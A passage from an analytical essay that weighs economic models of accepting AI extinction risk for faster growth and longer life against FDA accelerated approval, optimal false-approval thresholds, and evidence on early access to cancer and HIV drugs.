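Economists usually ask how much risk people would accept for higher incomes, and their answers depend even more on how quickly extra benefits lose their value. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind the 2024 article, gives a planner an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year at a fixed yearly risk of extinction. The planner should keep running it until

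value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, the planner should run the AI until people are rich enough for that ratio to reach ten. If the risk is 2 percent, the limit is five, which the ratio already exceeds, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

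How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on the curvature of utility (Jones's γ), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, however much people consume. The planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

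In a second model, the whole extinction risk comes at once, when the planner adopts the AI. Without the AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, first for an AI that only raises growth and then for one that also halves the death rate. He repeats this for an economic "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

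| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent, because people are already fairly close to the maximum benefit wealth can provide. Halving the death rate raises the justifiable risk to more than 25%, because longer life and extinction risk are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". In this model, each extra year of life is worth as much as the last, apart from discounting, whereas an extra dollar is worth less the richer a person is.

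A simple calculation explains most of that quarter. Jones's planner discounts the future at 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and adds people's 1 percent annual chance of dying, for a total of 2 percent. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent. This makes the future a third more valuable, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, to achieve it. Bostrom's now-or-never calculation works the same way, with a larger fall in the death rate.

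A planner who cares more about the distant future may accept less AI risk or more, depending on whether the AI lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the singularity case with γ = 2, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives don't get longer, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if the AI also halves the death rate. Jones's planner counts future people as well as present ones, and halving the death rate would lengthen the lives of every later generation.

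This result seems to contradict the usual view that concern for future generations favours caution. But it depends on the planner having only one chance. If people could adopt a safer version of the AI ten years later, waiting would delay the longer lives by ten years and leave the benefit to later generations almost intact. Jones leaves out safety research and says it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. The cutoffs would apply at that point.

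Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, used an extension of Jones's model to calculate the best pauses, but an error affected the results. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had searched for the best choice only among nearby options, and that a corrected version found pauses worth making in some cases.

Because people value their own lives highly, they also have reason to pay for safety research. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Faster safety research can also shorten the wait before deployment as well as lower the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, with a starting risk of 50 percent, doubling the rate of safety progress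 from 10 to 20 percent a year cuts the best wait from about nine and a half years to under eight, and the risk at deployment from 19 to 11 percent.

### Would success bring very long lives?

These large limits depend on AI greatly extending life. Bostrom considers a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, because a superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infectious diseases, and perhaps let people copy their minds onto computers. In reply to readers, he said he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when AI is quite dangerous.

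Once life expectancy is large, its exact value hardly affects the break-even risk. With a hazard of 2.5 percent and safety progress of 10 percent, the break-even risk is 12 percent for a life expectancy of 100 years, 16 percent for 200 years, 19 percent for 1,400 years, and 20 percent for an infinite one.

At today's death rate, a smaller gain could remove the reason to hurry. Suppose that a successful deployment, whenever it happens, gives everyone still alive another 100 years of life no better than today's. If deployment is delayed by a year, 0.76 percent of people die during the wait and miss those 100 years, an average loss of about nine months per person. But everyone who survives the wait gets an extra year of ordinary life before the 100 years begin. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile even if deployment were perfectly safe. On these assumptions, deaths alone are a reason to hurry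 only if success adds more than about 130 years of life.

Another assumption is that everyone gets the treatments. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy would be about 54 years, and the now-or-never limit would fall from 97 to 25 percent. Even that average would be misleading, because the other 99 people would bear the risk without getting the treatments.

Some people may also not want such long lives. Bostrom discusses the view that a life is complete at around seventy and further years add little. He suspects that this view mostly reflects the illness and loneliness of old age today, which the treatments would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their answers suggest that very old people still value staying alive, though the patients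 were not asked what risk of immediate death they would take for several more centuries.

### What if medicine gets there first?

Superintelligence may not be the only way to remove ageing. Suppose ordinary medicine has a probability p of giving everyone now alive the same 1,400 years. The now-or-never limit then becomes 97 percent multiplied by (1 − p), which is 87 percent if p is 10 percent and 49 percent if p is 50 percent.

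Medical progress also reduces the risk of dying while waiting. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Most of them could then expect to live many more decades, so it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer system. He estimates that they would be less likely to die during those 50 years than people now are during a ten-year wait. The treatment would not need to exist yet, as long as people had good reason to expect it.

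In the extreme case where medicine alone lowers the death rate to the level that superintelligence would have achieved, the formula for d* gives zero. Longer life is then no longer a reason to accept any deployment risk, though people might still want the other benefits. Bostrom tests this case in a more detailed model that allows a pause once AGI is ready to deploy. In one scenario with a 50 percent starting risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate. At a 1.5 percent rate, it is nearly 15 years.

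Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and readers criticised this omission because the probability could greatly change his conclusions. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. Progress against ageing has been slow, and new treatments need long clinical trials before they can reach most of the world. AI systems short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which Bostrom sees as a reason to start any pause as late as possible.

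Some readers proposed cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died during the wait might still benefit from a later, safer deployment, so fewer lives would be lost to delay. Bostrom sees at least a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up, and he thinks the social obstacles are formidable.

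## How far do drug standards relax for fatal diseases, and how far should they?

Unlike a dying patient deciding whether to try an unproven drug, a drug regulator has to decide for every patient at once. Accelerated approval in the United States provides a long record of a regulator accepting more risk because patients' alternatives are bad. There is also a mathematical model of how loose the rules should be.

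### Ordinary approval

To sell a new drug in the US, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks and that there is "substantial evidence" that it works. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an FDA draft guidance, explains that the evidence has to distinguish the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, placebo effects and biased observation. Companies therefore usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a comparison group, which takes a placebo or an existing treatment, and conceal who is taking which.

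Chance can still make a useless drug look good. By convention, a trial counts as positive only if a useless drug would produce results that good less than 2.5 percent of the time, so about one useless drug in 40 passes, which is the false-approval rate. Companies make their trials large enough that 80 or 90 percent of drugs with the hoped-for effect pass, so the false-rejection rate is 10 to 20 percent.

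The FDA has traditionally asked for two positive trials, a standard that a useless drug would meet only about once in 1,600 attempts. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a trade news column, the agency has often accepted one trial and some supporting evidence for rare or serious diseases.

### Accelerated approval

In the 1970s the FDA and the National Cancer Institute widened access to some new cancer drugs, but the larger change came with the HIV epidemic. Activists argued that patients with no other treatment should not have to suffer or die while researchers spent years verifying the benefits of promising medicines (USC Schaeffer Center, 2025). The FDA approved the first HIV drug, AZT, in 1987, and in 1992 it issued a general rule based on its experience with HIV. Congress wrote the procedure into law in 2012. By 2021 the FDA had approved about 300 drugs this way, according to the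 National Academies.

A drug qualifies for accelerated approval if it treats a serious condition and meets an unmet medical need, usually by offering something existing treatments do not. Its maker can then rely on a surrogate endpoint. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval Program* page gives laboratory measurements, X-ray images and physical signs as examples. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, which takes months, instead of whether patients live longer, which can take years. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. If researchers have already validated it as a predictor, the drug can go through ordinary approval.

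A company that uses a surrogate can often also omit the comparison group. Oncology NEWS International's *Is the accelerated FDA approval pathway decelerating?* describes the typical study as a small trial in which every patient takes the drug. Large tumours rarely shrink much on their own, so if many do, the drug is probably responsible. Survival is harder to interpret, because some patients live much longer than others whatever they take. A trial without a comparison group can therefore show that a drug shrinks tumours without establishing whether it lengthens life.

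In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. Companies have not always finished these trials promptly, and in 2022 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over the trials.

The legal standard of substantial evidence still applies to accelerated approval, as the FDA notes in a footnote to its draft. But the company only has to prove that the drug changes the surrogate, and patients take the risk that this change won't help them.

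Expanded access, unlike accelerated approval, lets patients with serious diseases take an experimental drug outside a trial when they have no comparable alternative and cannot join one. For a single patient, a doctor makes the request, and the company must agree to supply the drug and the FDA must allow it. The drug remains unapproved, and the company cannot market it. Expanded access is closer to the usual story of the dying patient, because the people who take the risk asked for the drug. Accelerated approval puts a drug on the market for everyone with the condition, including patients who might have done better on something else.

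### A fixed threshold

Neither procedure changes the accepted chance of approving an ineffective drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, reviewed published descriptions of accelerated approval and three other FDA programmes for serious diseases. They found no sign that the programmes used a different statistical threshold from ordinary approval or adjusted it to the severity of the disease. They add that the conventional thresholds came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding an effective drug from dying patients.

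The published rules do not fully describe what the FDA does. Accepting one trial instead of two makes a useless drug 40 times as likely to pass, even if the significance threshold for each trial stays at 2.5 percent. Reviewers also judge how much benefit a drug needs to justify its side effects. But these adjustments are informal, and no published formula connects them to how deadly a disease is.

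### The cost of each mistake

Montazerhodjat and Lo propose such a formula. In their model, a company tests a drug on n patients and compares them with n others. The drug is equally likely to do nothing except cause side effects or to improve patients' results by one-eighth of the standard deviation between patients. Before the trial, the regulator chooses its size and how good the results must be for approval.

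Let N be the number of people with the disease, c₁ the harm a useless drug does to each person who takes it, and c₂ the harm to each patient of going without a drug that works. The model counts these costs:

| | The drug is useless | The drug works |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator approves it | N × c₁ | 0 |
| Regulator rejects it | 0 | N × c₂ |
| Cost of the trial itself | n × c₁ | 0.00004 × n × N × c₂ |

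The last row applies whether the regulator approves or rejects the drug. If the drug is useless, the n patients who take it during the trial suffer its side effects. If it works, a larger trial makes everyone wait longer for it. The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does 4 percent as much harm as rejecting an effective drug would.

With a false-approval rate α and a false-rejection rate β, the expected harm is

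½ × [c₁ × (αN + n) + c₂ × N × (β + 0.00004n)].

For a trial of a given size, a stricter threshold lowers α but raises β. A larger trial can lower both, but it takes longer and exposes more people to a drug that may be useless. The best design is the combination of size and threshold with the lowest expected harm.

The best threshold has a simple interpretation. Suppose that, once the results are in, the drug has a probability p of working. Approving it then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × c₁ per patient, and rejecting it p × c₂. The regulator should approve when

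p > c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

If approving a drug that doesn't work is as harmful as rejecting one that does, regulators should approve a drug only if it is more likely than not to work. If a false rejection is ten times as harmful as a false approval, a one-in-eleven chance that the drug works is enough.

To estimate c₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo use the severity of the disease, which they calculate from a study of the causes of death and disability in the US in 2010:

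severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease).

A year lived with disability counts for more when the symptoms are worse. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, the last phase of an untreated cancer 0.519, and death 1. If 60 out of 100 people with a disease died within the year and the other 40 had symptoms with a weight of 0.25, the severity would be (60 + 10)/100, or 0.7. The actual calculation also adjusts for age.

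For c₁, they apply the same formula to the study's category "adverse effects of medical treatment", which gives 0.07. They use this value for every drug, although they note that early trials could supply a better figure for each drug.

| Disease | Severity | Approve if the chance that the drug works is above | Best false-approval rate | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% | 1,027 |
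| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 12% | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The conventional false-positive rate, the share of useless drugs approved, is 2.5 percent for all four diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the model's best rate would let through more than a quarter of useless drugs so that only about 1 percent of working drugs are rejected. The model assumes that half the drugs tested work, so about 22 percent of the approved ones would be useless. In the journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the best rate is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

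The model does not support dropping the comparison group or running very small trials. Even for pancreatic cancer, its recommended trial is randomised and has more than 2,000 participants, nearly a tenth of the Americans then living with the disease. Accelerated approval does the reverse, keeping the 2.5 percent threshold but relaxing the requirements for what the trial measures and whom it compares.

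The model sets a stricter standard for milder diseases. Of the 25 major causes of early death that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined, five should have a false-approval rate below 2.5 percent: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. These five account for about three-quarters of all the cases. For a disease with a severity of 0.01 and a population of 500,000 patients, the best rate is 0.4 percent. Anyone who uses this reasoning to loosen the rules for deadly diseases should therefore also accept tighter rules for most patients.

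Better treatment also weakens the case for leniency, because the severity figures reflect the treatments people already have. HIV gave rise to accelerated approval, but by 2010 its severity was only 0.10. Under this model, that justifies a false-approval rate of 2.8 percent, barely above the conventional rate.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The figure of 0.07 is the average harm among people who have suffered an adverse effect of treatment. Applying it to everyone who takes a useless drug assumes that they all suffer such an effect, which Montazerhodjat and Lo describe as a worst case. The figure is probably too high for a well-tolerated pill and too low for a harsh chemotherapy. It also leaves out the harm a useless drug might do by keeping patients from a better treatment.

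The best design depends on c₁ and c₂ only through their ratio. If side effects were twice as harmful, the model's formulas would give a best rate of about 13 percent for pancreatic cancer instead of 27.9. If they were half as harmful, the best rate for prostate cancer would rise from 1.2 to 2.5 percent, the conventional level. The finding that current rules are too lax for prostate cancer therefore depends on an estimate of harm that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

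Researchers can also ask patients how they weigh the harms. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices that differed in their risks and in how long and how well patients would live. Based on these choices, the best false-approval rate for a trial with 600 patients in each group was 3.2 percent, only slightly looser than the usual 2.5 percent even though heart failure is a serious disease. The best rate could fall below 2.5 percent for riskier devices or more cautious patients. Device manufacturers helped fund the study and would benefit from looser standards, so their influence is unlikely to explain why the increase was so small.

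The model's value for an effective drug is harder to defend. It sets the harm of a false rejection equal to the whole severity of the disease, as if every effective drug were a cure. But the trial is designed to detect an improvement of only an eighth of a standard deviation, which is small by most standards, and many effective cancer drugs extend life by only months. If an effective drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, a false rejection and a false approval would be about equally harmful, and the best false-approval rate would be about 4 percent.

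The model's assumption that half of drugs work matters just as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that if 60 percent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50, the best false-approval rate would rise to 51.2 percent. The regulator would then approve a drug even if patients taking it did marginally worse than the control group. Montazerhodjat and Lo present this as a reason to use the FDA's inside knowledge of which drugs are promising. But if only 20 percent of the drugs worked, the best rate would fall to about 7 percent.

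| Change to the pancreatic cancer example | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 27.9% |
| 60% of drugs work | 51.2% |
| 20% of drugs work | 7% |
| Side effects are twice as harmful | 13% |
| An effective drug removes half the burden of disease | 13% |
| An effective drug removes a tenth of the burden | 4% |
| 20% of drugs work, and those remove a tenth of the burden | 2% |

New drugs are often least likely to work for the deadliest diseases, whose patients have the most to gain from a lenient regulator. These diseases often lack a good treatment because researchers do not understand them well and earlier drugs have failed, and both are reasons to expect the next drug to fail too. The last row of the table combines low odds of success with a modest benefit. In that case, the best threshold is slightly stricter than the convention, even for pancreatic cancer.

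The model also assumes that companies would test the same drugs under any threshold, although a looser one would change which drugs are worth testing. A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing under the conventional threshold and a 27.9 percent chance under the model's, so a company testing useless drugs could expect eleven times as many approvals. Suppose companies responded by testing more useless drugs, and the share of tested drugs that work fell from 50 to 20 percent. More than half of the drugs approved under the model's threshold would then be useless. With the same mix of drugs, only a tenth of those approved under the conventional threshold would be useless, if 90 percent of effective drugs passed it.

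Approval can also make it harder to learn more about a drug. Patients who can get it from their doctor have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and a company already selling it has less to gain from testing it again. But easier approval also raises the expected return on good drugs as well as bad ones, and might lead companies to develop treatments they would otherwise abandon. Montazerhodjat and Lo model a single trial and a single decision, so their figures include none of these effects.

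These objections mostly concern how far the standard should relax. The basic reasoning is sound. If two diseases differ only in that one is deadlier, and effective drugs would do proportionally more good against it, the regulator should accept more false approvals for that disease. This reasoning also depends on a false approval doing limited harm, which would not be true of a mistake that killed everyone who took the drug.

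Rincon-Gonzalez, Selig and colleagues (2022) report in *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design* that few device makers and trial designers have adopted the approach, partly because there is little good data on what patients prefer.

### The FDA's 2026 proposals

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) leaves room for this kind of calculation. It covers trials that combine new results with earlier information. Researchers begin with a prior, an estimate of how well the drug is likely to work, and update it with the trial's results to get a probability that the drug is effective.

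The draft describes three ways to set the standard for success. Under the first, the company designs the trial so that a useless drug would pass at most 2.5 percent of the time. The FDA considers this suitable when the prior contains little information, or when the company uses Bayesian methods mainly to run a complicated trial.

A second option is to use the probability of effectiveness directly. If a drug has a 98 percent chance of working, it has a 2 percent chance of being useless, and the FDA and the company can decide whether that is low enough. This differs from a 2 percent false-approval rate, which is the chance that a drug would pass if it were useless. When favourable earlier results count towards success, a useless drug can pass more than 2.5 percent of the time. The FDA had already accepted some use of earlier results in 2022, when it approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent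 repeated gut infections, after an analysis that combined the main trial with an earlier one.

Under the third option, the standard can depend on how serious the disease is, what other treatments are available, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A company could choose the threshold that minimises expected harm, as Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend. The draft does not specify a threshold for any disease.

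The second and third options both allow a higher false-approval rate. One does so because there is more evidence that the drug works, which could also be true of a drug for a mild condition such as hay fever, and only the other does so because patients are in greater danger.

Gelman, a statistician, and co-authors van Zwet and Więcek welcomed the draft in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, published in the medical journal JAMA in March 2026. The FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-approval rate when a trial uses an informative prior, which they call a major break with the past. They worry most that companies could choose optimistic priors, and they want each company to state its prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result. They also note that the draft gives less concrete advice about the standard for success than about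 priors. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses the work the draft requires of companies, which must justify their priors and success criteria and show in advance how the trial is likely to perform.

The prior can also make approval harder. The FDA suggests a sceptical prior may be appropriate when several closely related drugs have failed, which will often be true of diseases that still have no treatment.

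The law also limits how far the FDA could follow the model. It requires evidence from which experts could fairly conclude that a drug "will have the effect" its maker claims. Experts could hardly conclude that about a drug with a 9 percent chance of working, the model's threshold for pancreatic cancer. Adopting that threshold in full would probably require changing the law.

A second change applied to drugs in general. In February, senior FDA officials Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that the agency would normally ask for one main trial plus supporting evidence instead of two trials. Former FDA officials interviewed in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The practical change may be small­er than it sounds,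 since more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one main trial, according to BioPharma Dive. But the new default gives drugs for mild diseases a concession that the FDA had often reserved for rare or serious ones, whereas Montazerhodjat and Lo's model would make the standard for mild diseases stricter.

The June draft on substantial evidence sets out the policy in detail and ties the threshold to the odds that a drug works. If those odds are low, for instance because scientists do not understand the disease well, the FDA warns that a single trial at the 2.5 percent level may let through too many ineffective drugs. In some other circumstances, it may accept a looser threshold. The seriousness of the disease and the lack of other treatments help determine whether one trial is enough, but again the agency gives no formula. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues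 Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that companies ask for examples of when a looser or stricter threshold would apply.

In the June draft, the FDA also prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive, where feasible, and treats surrogates as an alternative. Arnold & Porter see this as a possible sign that the agency is becoming less willing to grant accelerated approval. The more often drugs approved on surrogates have gone on to lengthen lives, the more patients would lose if the FDA granted fewer of these approvals.

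## Did early access to unproven cancer drugs lengthen lives?

More than 80 percent of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020 were for cancer drugs, so cancer offers the best evidence on whether patients gained from taking unproven treatments. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated the gain for patients in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Early access added about 76,000 years of life, or five months per patient on average, but nearly half the patients took drugs that did not extend survival.

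### Measuring the gain

The FDA approves a drug separately for each disease or group of patients, so one drug can have several accelerated approvals. Naci and colleagues studied 90 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2012 to 2020, leaving out seven for which they had no Medicare spending data. They defined early access as the period from accelerated approval until regular approval, withdrawal or the end of 2020, whichever came first. They assumed that without accelerated approval, patients who started the drug in that period would have received standard treatment instead.

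Medicare publishes how many people take each drug but not what they take it for. The researchers therefore used a large private insurer's claims to estimate how many people started each drug for the relevant cancer. In 2013, for example, 645 people in the government-run part of Medicare took brentuximab vedotin, a lymphoma drug. About 85 percent were new users, and half of those took it for a use with accelerated approval. Adding people with private Medicare plans brought the estimate to 381 patients.

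The researchers then used clinical trial results available by November 2024 to compare how long patients lived on the new drug and on standard treatment. To turn median survival into a full survival curve, they assumed patients die at a constant rate. If half the patients were alive after 12 months on standard treatment and after 18 months on the new drug, average survival would be about 17 months on standard treatment and 26 on the drug, a gain of nine months. The researchers counted only the time patients gained before the end of 2022.

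### Three approvals produced most of the gain

An estimated 178,708 Medicare patients received early access and together gained 76,164 life-years. Three approvals accounted for 68.4 percent of that total: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for the most common type of lung cancer. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab help the immune system attack tumours. Pemetrexed is an older chemotherapy drug that the FDA approved in this case for use with pembrolizumab and a third drug.

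Only ten of the 90 approvals added six months or more of life per patient. Another 35 added less than that, 41 added nothing, and four shortened patients' lives.

| Cancer | Patients with early access | Average gain per patient | Extra spending per life-year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 19 months | $26,000 |
| Lung cancer | 30,501 | 9 months | $91,000 |
| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 5 months | $384,000 |
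| Breast cancer | 31,245 | 19 days | $4.5 million |
| All 90 approvals | 178,708 | 5 months | $263,000 |

Outside melanoma and lung cancer, the average gain was less than two months. Lymphoma patients lost life-years overall, while Medicare spent an extra $2.8 billion on their drugs.

The small gain in breast cancer partly reflects how long each drug stayed in the early-access period. Three of the six breast cancer approvals were for drugs that extended survival, but these spent an average of only 16 months in early access, compared with 36 months for the others. Most early-access patients therefore took the drugs that did not help them live longer. This can happen with any cancer, because a drug that is quickly shown to work moves to regular approval, while a poor one may stay on the market for years before a final decision.

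Across all cancers, 45.3 percent of patients took drugs that proved to extend survival, 48.2 percent took drugs that did not, and the rest took drugs whose effect on survival was unknown. The balance worsened over time. In 2020, 17,455 patients started drugs without a survival benefit and 9,517 started drugs with one. The share of patients taking drugs for uses that later lost approval was 17 percent over the whole period but 25.8 percent in 2020.

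Naci and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have accepted weaker evidence, or that companies and the agency may have taken longer to complete trials and act on the results. Part of the rise may also come from the study's design. In 2012 every approval in the sample was new, but by 2020 many of the successful drugs had moved to regular approval, so slow or failing ones made up a larger share of those that remained.

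Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or $263,371 per life-year gained. US health economists usually consider a treatment good value at up to $100,000 to $150,000 per year of healthy life. The high cost per life-year partly reflects drug prices, since halving the extra cost would have lowered the figure to about $132,000. But $11.9 billion of the extra spending went to drugs with no survival benefit, nearly twice the $6.7 billion that went to drugs that extended survival.

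### How reliable are the estimates?

For 33 of the 90 approvals, trials had not established whether the drug extended survival, in some cases because the trials had no comparison group. Naci and colleagues counted the gain as zero where survival data were missing altogether. This probably made little difference to the total, because only 6.5 percent of patients took drugs whose effect on survival was unknown. If each of them had gained the average five months, the total would rise by about 5,000 life-years, or 7 percent.

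The assumption of a constant death rate could matter more. If a drug keeps a minority of patients alive for many years, a survival curve based on the median will understate the average gain. Stopping the count in 2022 also leaves out any years patients lived after that. Both choices may have made the most successful drugs look less valuable than they were.

Other choices probably made the gain look larger. Naci and colleagues counted any improvement in survival, even when it could have been due to chance. Nivolumab had three accelerated approvals for melanoma. When insurance claims did not show which one applied, the researchers assigned every patient to the use with the largest benefit.

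The estimates cover only how long people lived. Survival data include deaths from side effects, but Naci and colleagues did not count harm from nonfatal ones, which may be worse for older patients with several illnesses. They also left out improvements in quality of life, although they cite research finding that fewer than 5 percent of the cancer drugs the FDA approved between 2000 and 2020 improved it.

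The researchers recalculated the cost per life-year under nine other sets of assumptions. They varied the standard treatments and their prices, assigned patients to less beneficial uses of the same drug, predicted missing survival results from surrogate endpoints, and changed the length of the early-access period. They judged their findings stable, although the cost per life-year rose when they assigned patients to less beneficial uses.

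A rival study by Benedict and colleagues (2024) reached a much larger total. The commentary *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* reports its estimate that about 911,000 US cancer patients gained 263,000 life-years, with a range of 148,000 to 368,000 under different assumptions. The drug company Johnson & Johnson acknowledges in *How the FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Extended Cancer Survival* that it funded the study. Naci and colleagues object that the study excluded 47 percent of eligible approvals and relied partly on non-randomised trials.

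Both studies found that patients gained a few months of life on average. Benedict and colleagues' figures come to about three and a half months per patient, compared with five in Naci and colleagues' study. Benedict and colleagues' total is larger because they counted about five times as many patients.

### HIV drugs and imatinib

Accelerated approval's most famous successes came before 2012. The FDA granted it to two HIV drugs, lamivudine and saquinavir, in late 1995 and to a third, indinavir, in March 1996. Saquinavir and indinavir are protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce, and doctors combined them with older drugs. US AIDS deaths then fell from 49,351 in 1995 to 36,792 in 1996, 21,222 in 1997 and 17,047 in 1998, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Rate of Decline in AIDS Deaths Falls by More Than Half*.

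Trial results soon confirmed that the combinations saved lives. In February 1997 researchers stopped a trial early because adding indinavir to two older drugs had worked so well in people with advanced HIV. NIAID's *Study Confirms that Combination Treatment Using a Protease Inhibitor Can Delay HIV*, an announcement from the US government's infectious disease institute, reports that the trial had 1,156 participants, and that eight patients taking three drugs died, compared with 18 taking two. Including those deaths, there were 33 cases of disease progression among patients taking three drugs and 63 among those taking two. Indinavir had been on the market for 11 months when the trial ended.

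Surviving those months could add many more years of life, because treatment kept improving. NIH's *AIDS Drugs Have Saved 3 Million Years of Life* (2006) describes a computer model of patients entering AIDS care in different periods. Of those who entered in 1996 or 1997, an estimated 86 percent lived to benefit from the next generation of treatment, compared with 39 percent of those who entered between 1993 and 1995. The 1996–97 patients lived an average of nearly eight years longer than they would have without treatment.

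The second success was imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a rare blood cancer. Before the drug, five-year survival was 32 percent, according to *There's new hope for some leukemia patients*, an article in the trade magazine Drug Topics. In May 2001, the FDA granted accelerated approval for patients who had advanced disease or for whom the older drug interferon had failed. A large trial in newly diagnosed patients was already under way. After 19 months, tests could no longer find the abnormal chromosome behind the disease in 74 percent of patients taking imatinib, compared with 8.5 percent of those on the older treatment, according to the review *From fatal disease to functional cure*. After ten years, 83 percent of the imatinib group were alive.

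Most patients in the comparison group switched to imatinib after about nine months, so the trial could not directly measure how much the drug lengthened lives. The comparison with earlier survival rates is also imperfect, because those rates include patients diagnosed at a later stage. But the difference is very large, and evidence from patients outside clinical trials is similar. *Is There a Role for Dose Modification of TKI Therapy in CML?* cites Swedish data in which patients diagnosed in 2013 lost an average of only three years of life to the disease.

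### How much of the benefit came from earlier approval?

A drug that works would probably have reached patients eventually under the ordinary rules, so the benefit of accelerated approval is only the time it saved. One measure of that time is the gap between a drug's accelerated and regular approval dates. The dates below come from the FDA's two *Verified Clinical Benefit* lists, one for infectious diseases and one for cancer.

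| Drug and use | Accelerated approval | Regular approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamivudine, HIV | November 1995 | April 1997 | 17 months |
| Saquinavir, HIV | December 1995 | September 1996 | 10 months |
| Indinavir, HIV | March 1996 | February 1998 | 23 months |
| Imatinib, advanced leukaemia or after interferon | May 2001 | December 2003 | 31 months |
| Pembrolizumab, melanoma after other drugs | September 2014 | December 2015 | 15 months |
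| Nivolumab, melanoma after other drugs | December 2014 | March 2019 | 50 months |

For HIV, the gaps overstate the time saved. Another protease inhibitor, ritonavir, received full approval for advanced HIV in March 1996, according to FDA's *HIV/AIDS Historical Time Line 1995-1999*. So the patients closest to death could have had a drug of this type from that month even without accelerated approval. Expanded access had also supplied lamivudine to 29,430 people before its approval, according to FDA's *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval of New Therapies Related to HIV/AIDS*.

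AIDS deaths were also falling before most patients could have benefited from the new protease inhibitors. CDC, the US public health agency, estimated in *1996 HIV/AIDS Trends Provide Evidence of Success in HIV Prevention and Treatment* that there were 12 percent fewer deaths in the first half of 1996 than a year earlier.

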